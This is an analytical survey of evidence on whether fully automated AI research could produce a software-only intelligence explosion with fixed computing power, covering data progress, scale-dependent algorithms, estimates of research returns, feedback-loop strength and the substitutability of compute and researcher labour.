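Better training data may explain much of the progress that these experiments leave out. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* quotes an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for progress that compute doesn't explain. He thinks most of it comes from data. According to Epoch AI, his evidence includes the shift from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. He also points to the money spent on training data. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

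Data can save a great deal of compute. In an early example of distillation, a model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of the larger model it learned from, using about 3 per cent of the training compute. Part of this saving is only apparent, because the 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have to use them to train both models.

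Dwarkesh Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the gains from better data with those from better model design. They took one published design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, while replacing GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well short of the factor of 44 that multiplying the two gains would predict.

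Patel and Han judged their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because a model's loss isn't comparable across collections of text. The choice of tests affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on older text from pages linked on Reddit, probably because the tests reward ordinary English prose. The ranking might have been very different with coding tests.

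Their result may also weaken in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which the developer then has to repeat. Forethought cites a study that found filtering harmful once a model had enough compute. Many changes to model design help more in large models than in small ones, because they keep training stable or stop memory running out in very large runs. They therefore contribute little in a small test, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered much less than research on data.

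Even so, data seems to explain some things that scale dependence can't. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel draws a similar lesson from the fact that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that followers can extract training data by querying a leading model but can't extract the leader's training tricks. But followers also learn from published methods, so the short lag is suggestive at best.

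The word "algorithmic" therefore covers activities that a freeze would affect differently. Inventing a learning method takes researchers and experiments. Synthetic data takes compute to generate, and expert examples take paid human work. Filtering existing text is probably the easiest of these to automate. Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could test filters by training models on the results, so this kind of progress might speed up a lot. If so, the finding that data drives progress is compatible with an explosion, unless useful data runs short. But a single rate for all these activities doesn't show how much past progress came from research that AI systems could do much more of on fixed chips.

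### Davidson's correction

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, mixture-of-experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If researchers discover the method when runs are small and measure it after runs have grown, they credit the discovery with a gain that came partly from additional chips, which inflates r. During a software-only singularity, compute would hardly grow between the discovery of a method and its use.

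The size of the error depends on how far compute rises between the two algorithms being compared. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. To measure a year's progress, the company asks how much compute its 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, then

gain across models = 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

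This figure includes whatever the new algorithms gained from the threefold larger run. To remove it, the company should train a model with its 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the year before. That smaller model will be weaker than the real 2026 model, so the old algorithms need less compute to match it. If they need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, then

gain at fixed compute = (2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

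Davidson thinks companies measure progress in roughly the first way, and probably every few months. In that case, compute grows only modestly between comparisons, whereas academic studies that use the LSTM as a baseline include many years of compute growth. The Gundlach exponents support him. If training compute triples, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by only about 50 per cent, even though that is the most scale-dependent change anyone has measured. More frequent comparisons shrink the error further. If the improvements in Davidson's example arrived evenly over the year and the company compared its algorithms every three months, the overstatement would fall from about 33 per cent a year to about 7 per cent.

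A small bias can still matter if r is close to 1. On Davidson's invented yearly figures, the correction reduces a gain of 3.3 times to 2.5 times, or from 1.74 doublings to 1.32, which lowers r by about a quarter. Applied to 1.2, the median in Forethought's simulation, it would give about 0.9 and turn a slow acceleration into a slowdown. With quarterly comparisons, the same 1.2 would fall only to about 1.1, still above the threshold. The argument therefore depends on how often companies make these comparisons, and Davidson says he is guessing at that frequency.

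Neither calculation measures whether researchers could have made the discoveries without growing compute. Holding the final test at 10^25 FLOP removes the benefit of a larger run, but the company may have found its 2026 algorithms by running larger experiments than it did the year before. Tillman thinks scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as experiments grow, because a large gain stands out even when researchers implement the method badly. Davidson's correction gives the value of each discovery on fixed chips, but the number of discoveries could still fall.

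AI companies could settle much of this by publishing, from their own records, the scaling curve for each generation of algorithms and the results of training each new generation with the previous generation's compute. The dates of the comparisons would show how much compute had grown between them, and a record of experiment budgets would help with the question of discovery. Davidson urges companies to release this kind of data, and the same case appears in the description of Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Tillman and Davidson.

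The closest thing to such a release so far is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of the company's models on its internal code. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce major results in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the recent fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

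Since OpenAI did not disclose the training compute of each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better algorithms. OpenAI's models improved greatly during the flat years, mostly through reasoning and other post-training. None of the experiments on scale dependence covers these methods. Tillman suspects that they also depend on scale, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes and a weak model rarely succeeds. No one has published a curve showing how much compute these methods save at different scales.

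## Whether research returns are high enough

Software may be improving quickly only because research effort is growing quickly, so fast progress alone does not imply that automated research would accelerate. To judge whether it would, economists compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. The ratio of the first growth rate to the second is r, the returns to research effort.

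### One growth rate divided by another

If software and research input both grow at a constant rate, Jones's equation gives

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

If efficiency triples in a year, it doubles about 1.6 times. If research input doubles over the same year, r is about 1.6, and if input triples instead, r is 1.

Estimates of the two rates vary enough to put r well above or well below the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) and eight co-authors, collects many of them. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while estimates of software progress range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The table shows the r that each combination implies.

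| Annual growth in software efficiency | r if research input doubles each year | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small runs) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, the largest runs) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3 times (pre-training, Ho's 2024 estimate) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 10 times (all AI software, Ho's 2026 estimate) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

Errors in measuring output can bias estimates of r in either direction. Leaving out post-training makes them too low, and counting gains from larger training runs makes them too high. Input is also hard to measure, because researchers borrow ideas from outside the field or company being studied. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which carry a signal past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to computer vision. If the fields that supply such ideas grow more slowly than the field being studied,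 true input has grown more slowly than measured input, and the true r is higher than estimated.

### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI. They compared growth in published research, their proxy for research effort, with earlier estimates of how quickly each subfield's algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies wholly above the threshold.

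Publications are a poor measure of the work that goes on inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also tried OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, the company's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while the efficiency of language models grew by about 1.1. With a weight of roughly two thirds for compute, based on its share of research spending, the result is

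r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

For language models, changing the measure of input halves r and moves it below the threshold. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that experiment compute stops growing. Ho and Whitfill say that correcting for this could put all their estimates below 1.

Evidence from other software doesn't settle whether research returns are high enough. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, compared published estimates, and the central figure for computer chess is 0.83.

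### From r to a tenfold acceleration

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's three subfield estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster than today about 17 months after full automation. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Better software alone has recently been doubling training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after automation took that long, the eight or nine doublings needed for a tenfold acceleration would take about 17 months.

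As Chan and colleagues say, this holds only if r stays the same and no other obstacle arises. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in pace when millions of AI researchers replace a few thousand people.

In another respect, the calculation is optimistic, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, while growth models often assume a λ below 1. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and nearly four years if it were 0.5. If r is below 1, as the intervals for two of the three subfields allow, the tenfold acceleration would never happen.

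### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

These estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

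In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as a gain in efficiency, since Tadepalli treats higher quality and lower compute use as interchangeable within a task.

Suppose that only efficiency improves. AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, but research needs every task, so the ones that only people can do hold up the rest. If people supply a fixed amount of labour, L, and AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can never exceed

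L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour then raises output at most sixfold over what people would achieve alone. If it can do nine tenths of them, the ceiling is about 370 times.

If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of task, but the same chips still supply the same amount of AI labour, spread across more tasks. Research output can't exceed human and AI labour combined, and neither is growing. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without those gains, the population is fixed and can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

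An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both kinds of improvement. The lower return determines how progress eventually behaves.

For efficiency, Tadepalli's main source is a study of the inference compute that openly available models need to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Better algorithms cut this amount by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because the study covers few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates based on training, which brings the rate down to 2.5. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms, the efficiency return is

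0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The GPQA figure alone would give 1.36.

Capability is harder to measure, because no company has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and excludes the rest, which came from additional compute. He estimates from the mix of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work people still do. These figures give a capability return of 3.45.

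The apparent margin in the capability figure depends on METR's 96 tasks having the same mix of lengths as real AI research. METR designed these tasks to test models, not to represent how researchers spend their time. The method also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which may not be true of work such as choosing a research direction.

To see how uncertain the result is, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence.

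| Which returns are above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency, which had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations, is the likelier obstacle. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

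The model also leaves out much of the dispute about software alone. All its compute is inference compute for running automated researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't slow progress. People always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so the model doesn't cover the case where AI does everything. It also doesn't allow for growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which Ord shows is possible.

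### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* looks at the present, when AI does only part of it. In the model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three terms, and progress accelerates without outside help if

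r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and his co-authors set r at 1, assuming that efficiency and research inputs have each been tripling every year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency would add about 6.5 points, as the same increase in training compute did for past models. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself. At that threshold, each additional ECI point makes research about 15 per cent more productive.

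To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. On these figures, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

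The true strength may be lower still. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to human labour, which is one of several inputs to research. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But values of r other than 1 are also defensible. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the same 9 per cent would give a strength of 1.06, just above the threshold.

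An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth about 17 per cent. The paper argues that the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. It also cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. That suggests AI has become much more useful for research. It also means research input has been growing faster than staff numbers imply, which would lower r unless software progress sped up too. A later METR study, which an OpenAI employee discusses in *Iron Makes Iron*, found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, though growth in compute may explain some of that.

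### Naam's factor of five to ten

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and his co-authors, but their figures imply that the loop would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Two changes to their inputs are enough to produce Naam's range. The first is to count labour as only part of research. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times. The second is to assume a smaller gain in productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2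 times. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be under each assumption, with r still at 1.

| Gain in staff productivity over 16 ECI points | If labour is the only input | If labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 21.9 |

Naam may have combined the evidence differently, but his range is reasonable given the evidence for 2025 and early 2026. The range is no more certain than the survey answers it is based on.

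One could object that Naam's result depends on his choice of axes. Each ECI point represents roughly the same percentage increase in effective compute, so exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line. On an ordinary chart of METR's time horizon, the same progress appears as a steep upward curve. The objection somewhat weakens another of his arguments, that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

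This objection is weaker against his estimate of the loop's strength, because capability appears in two of the three terms and its units cancel out. If the ECI had twice as many points, each point would add half as much to productivity, but a given gain in efficiency would produce twice as many points. The choice of scale would matter only if future points were worth more to researchers than past ones, which may well be the case.

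The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also estimated a model of AI improving itself. They find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

A software-only singularity is still possible even if each doubling of software takes more research than the one before. Under full automation, progress can accelerate unless the research required at least doubles each time. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an example of AI researchers writing papers.

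### Why the estimates differ

These results look further apart than they are, because the authors measure different things.

| Estimate | Output | Input | AI's role in research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields | Algorithmic efficiency | Published research | Does all of it | r of 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Training efficiency | Staff and compute | Does all of it | r of about 0.96 |
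| GovAI | Mainly inference efficiency, plus the share of tasks AI can do | Staff | Does a growing share, but never all | Returns of 1.07 and 3.45 |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Training efficiency and ECI points | Staff and compute | Does what it does today | Loop strength of about 0.56 |
| Naam | As in the row above | As in the row above | Does what it does today | Loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 |

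The largest difference is in how much of the research AI does. A model of full automation assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency today raises research effort only about one and a half times, on the figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because people still do much of the work. An r above 1 describes what would happen after AI systems took over research, so it is compatible with a feedback loop that is too weak today.

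For the same reason, Naam's figure is better evidence about the present than about full automation. He doubts that even fully autonomous AI would set off an explosion, but his case for that has to rest on other grounds. One of these, which he sets out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is that additional agents working in parallel soon stop helping with harder problems. If so, twice as many automated researchers would be worth much less than twice the research effort.

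The choice of input matters nearly as much. An estimate that counts only staff credits them with progress that a growing stock of chips may have made possible. Including compute corrects for this, but compute would stop growing in a freeze. Estimates that measure output by training efficiency aren't directly comparable with those that use inference efficiency. Tadepalli's preference for inference efficiency makes sense for counting researchers, but it leaves him with a shorter and noisier record. His staff figures start in late 2022, while his GPQA figures run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

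### Data that would narrow the range

Better data on how fast efficiency is growing would help most, because that rate is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. AI companies could supply this data by publishing how much compute each new model needs to complete a fixed set of research tasks, and how much their staff and compute grew over the same months. Even publishing the amount of compute used to train their main models would help, because public estimates have become unreliable for models released since 2024.

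A breakdown of research spending would give a better measure of input. Cunningham and his co-authors found no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems that do research, although this may now be the fastest-growing part of research spending. They would also like a randomised trial in which some researchers get a new model and others keep the old one. Comparing the two groups would show how much a gain in capability increases research output, the least certain term in the loop, without relying on researchers' impressions of their own productivity.

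Anthropic already has some of the data. It has sorted its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it, but it has published only the totals. If Anthropic published the full list and updated it with each new model, Tadepalli could measure directly how fast the human share of research is shrinking, instead of estimating it from METR's test tasks.

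## Whether more researchers can make up for fixed computing power

Most estimates of r don't show what would happen if the number of researchers grew but the supply of chips didn't. A larger workforce might not be able to run more experiments, but it could design each one more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. People disagree about how much that extra care would help, and whether it would keep helping as the workforce grew a thousandfold.

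### A formula with a ceiling

Economists usually describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The version used in this dispute has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one input replaces the other equally easily whatever the mix. For AI research it is

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to their starting levels. Y is the resulting research effort, and α is the weight of compute. ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other, and equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.

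To find the ceiling, hold K at 1, give both inputs a weight of 0.5 and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a large number raised to a negative power is small. With unlimited labour, what remains is

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so an unlimited number of researchers would only double research effort. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5, which has no ceiling.

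| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

Economists' estimates of the substitution parameter for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks. Those values would cap research at about 2 to 100 times its starting pace. The manufacturing estimate that Epoch AI used corresponds to −0.4, which gives a cap of less than six times.

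Davidson considers the weight α less important than ρ, but α also has a large effect on the ceiling. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is 1.5^5, or about 8, instead of 32.

### Why one parameter matters so much

When research is fully automated but the supply of chips is fixed, better software supplies more labour but no more physical compute for experiments. Progress then accelerates only if r times labour's share is above 1, where labour's share is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1 per cent. If labour and compute have equal weights, this share starts at one half, so r has to be above 2.

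The share changes as labour grows, unless ρ is 0. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what an explosion would require in the long run.

| ρ | Labour's share in the long run | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 (substitutes) | Approaches 1 | r above 1 |
| 0 | Stays at 1 − α | r above 1/(1 − α), or 2 with equal weights |
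| Below 0 (complements) | Approaches 0 | Each improvement makes the next one easier to find |

If the condition in the bottom row held, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. An r of 1.5, for example, can imply either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether ρ is above or below zero.

A slightly negative ρ would still allow a great deal of progress first. Forethought's essay argues that values between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until AI labour is around 100,000 times the human contribution. That is roughly right for the speed of research, at least early on. If labour increases a hundredfold, effort rises 6-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 10-fold at ρ = 0. Acceleration is more sensitive to ρ. At ρ = −0.2, the same increase cuts labour's share from 50 to 28 per cent, and r would have to exceed 3.5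 for progress to keep speeding up. Research could therefore be several times faster than today but already slowing down.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 2. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

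Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute in FLOP. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve with fixed compute. They then measured compute in near-frontier experiments, dividing each company's research compute by its training compute, to allow for the possibility that researchers need bigger experiments as models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

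The two answers conflict because the price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because developers enlarged their models so quickly. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is priced by the FLOP, and so got cheaper, companies were probably substituting it for researchers, but if it is priced by the near-frontier experiment, and so got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

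The data are too weak to choose between these readings. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect the FLOP estimate. The near-frontier estimate is less reliable, because the assumption fixes the number of experiments at the same level for every company and year. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the fitted equation, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) offers little reassurance. Wu's later work with Denain attributes less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute to final runs, which suggests that much of the compute counted as training may have been used for experiments.

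Other inputs are rough too. The staff counts don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and the other wage figures come from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. The sample has 27 company-years, although the date ranges listed in the paper add up to 25.

| Data used | σ, compute in FLOP | σ, near-frontier experiments |
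|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the bottom row is an exception. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the FLOP estimate below 1, which makes the inputs weak complements with a ceiling of roughly 325 times at equal weights. The margin of error also includes values just above 1, where there is no ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

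### The correction that takes r below 1

Anson Ho and Whitfill adjusted their own estimates of r for fixed experiment compute by assuming that ρ is 0, in which case r only has to be multiplied by labour's weight. This assumption favours an explosion, since any negative ρ would eventually hold research back more.

Ho and Whitfill based the weight on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which gives compute a weight of 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company, gives about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill took the average, roughly two thirds, so labour's weight is one third and every estimate of r is divided by three. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Even the top of the range for language models, 3.21, drops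 to 1.07.

The size of the correction depends on using share of spending to measure usefulness, which is reasonable only if companies divide their budgets so that another dollar of compute buys as much progress as another dollar of staff. Companies whose staff and computing budgets are growing this quickly may be far from that balance. Greenblatt's guesses put the weight of labour at 0.6, which would leave language models at 1.13, just above the threshold, and computer vision at 0.76. The correction makes an explosion look less likely, but choosing a different weight can reverse that conclusion for language models.

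### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that a formula fitted to the wider economy applies here. In the data behind the usual estimates, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to 0. Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought's essay adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

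The economic estimates also count additional workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. If they assumed the company had the same chips, that gain alone exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But he infers that range from his intuition about the ceiling, which is what the critics dispute.

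His more fundamental point is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software gains raise the number of experiments as fast as they raise the number of researchers, the two inputs grow at the same rate. Research effort then grows in proportion to the software level whatever ρ is, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu note that this benefit disappears if the required experiments grow along with the leading model. Smaller experiments avoid this problem only if they keep shrinking relative to the leading model. If results from runs a thousandth of its size carry over to it, a developer can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that gain comes only once. For the number to keep growing, researchers would have to learn as much from runs a ten-thousandth of the size, then a hundred-thousandth.

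Davidson observes that progress has not slowed even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against the view that computing power limits progress very strictly. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if computing power were frozen, because the leading developers kept buying more chips and could have maintained their own number of large experiments.

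Better choice of experiments could also save compute, but AI agents tested in early 2026 were poor at it. In the standard version of *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents could make three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a variant, they could divide the compute for the first two runs however they liked, and they often did worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved a research agent to more powerful chips and found no consistent improvement. The average score from an automated reviewer was 4.26, compared with 4.51 before. The paper attributes this to how the agent designed its experiments. These results support Davidson's view that skill in using compute matters and has room to improve. They also show that agents able to write code do not automatically have this skill, but they do not measure how much compute a much better researcher could save.

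Finally, Davidson argues that the formula treats progress as limited by the scarcest input, while a developer may have several independent routes to better AI. Improving scaffolding or data might require few large experiments, and one good route would be enough. This would not help for long if the routes that need few large experiments ran out first. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. At Ho's estimate of tenfold software progress a year, that increase would take five years.

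### The record since AlexNet

A reader of Davidson's essay objected that a clearly negative ρ fits badly with the history of deep learning. The reader estimated that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while research labour grew by three or four. If ρ were −0.4, a gap that large would make one of the two inputs almost useless.

Suppose compute and labour were in balance in 2012 and compute then outgrew labour ten-thousandfold. Another tenfold increase in compute would now raise research effort by only about 4 per cent, and companies would have little reason to buy more chips for research. If they are in balance today instead, labour's share of the effect in 2012 would have been under 3 per cent, and hiring more researchers then would have been nearly pointless. Neither scenario is believable. If compute and labour were complements,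 compute's share of spending should also have fallen as it got cheaper, but AI companies have not cut that share.

Davidson agreed that this counts against values below −0.2 if K stands for raw compute. The objection is much weaker if K stands for near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude and may have fallen. The field's history therefore makes a fixed limit per FLOP look unlikely, but it is compatible with a limit on large experiments.

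### How long training takes

Even a developer with enough chips for every experiment would have to wait for training runs to finish. Forethought suggests that efficiency gains could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. Suppose the first run takes 90 days and each new generation of software is ten times as efficient. The developer could split each gain evenly, making the next run about 3.2 times shorter and its effective size about 3.2 times larger. Successive runs would take 90, 28, 9 and 3 days, and so on, with all the runs after the first taking about six weeks in total. On these assumptions, training time would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

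The example assumes that researchers find each tenfold gain in time for the next run. They would have about four weeks to find one gain, nine days for the next and three days for the one after that. If experiments take longer than that, shortening the final run achieves little. Each model also improves less on the last than it would if the developer put the whole gain into a larger effective run.

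Giving the run more chips shortens it only up to a point. A run that uses a tenth of a year's compute would take more than five weeks even on every chip the company has, and all other research would stop in the meantime. As Trammell points out, some calculations also have to wait for earlier ones, which sets a further minimum on the run's length. Any such minimum would limit the speed of progress even if researchers and compute were perfect substitutes, so a favourable estimate of ρ would not remove the limit.

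### An experiment with random budgets

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) illustrates why the budgets should be random. In 312 runs by AI coding agents, runs that used more of their compute tended to score higher than others with the same agent and model (correlation 0.55). But an agent may use more compute because its search is already going well.

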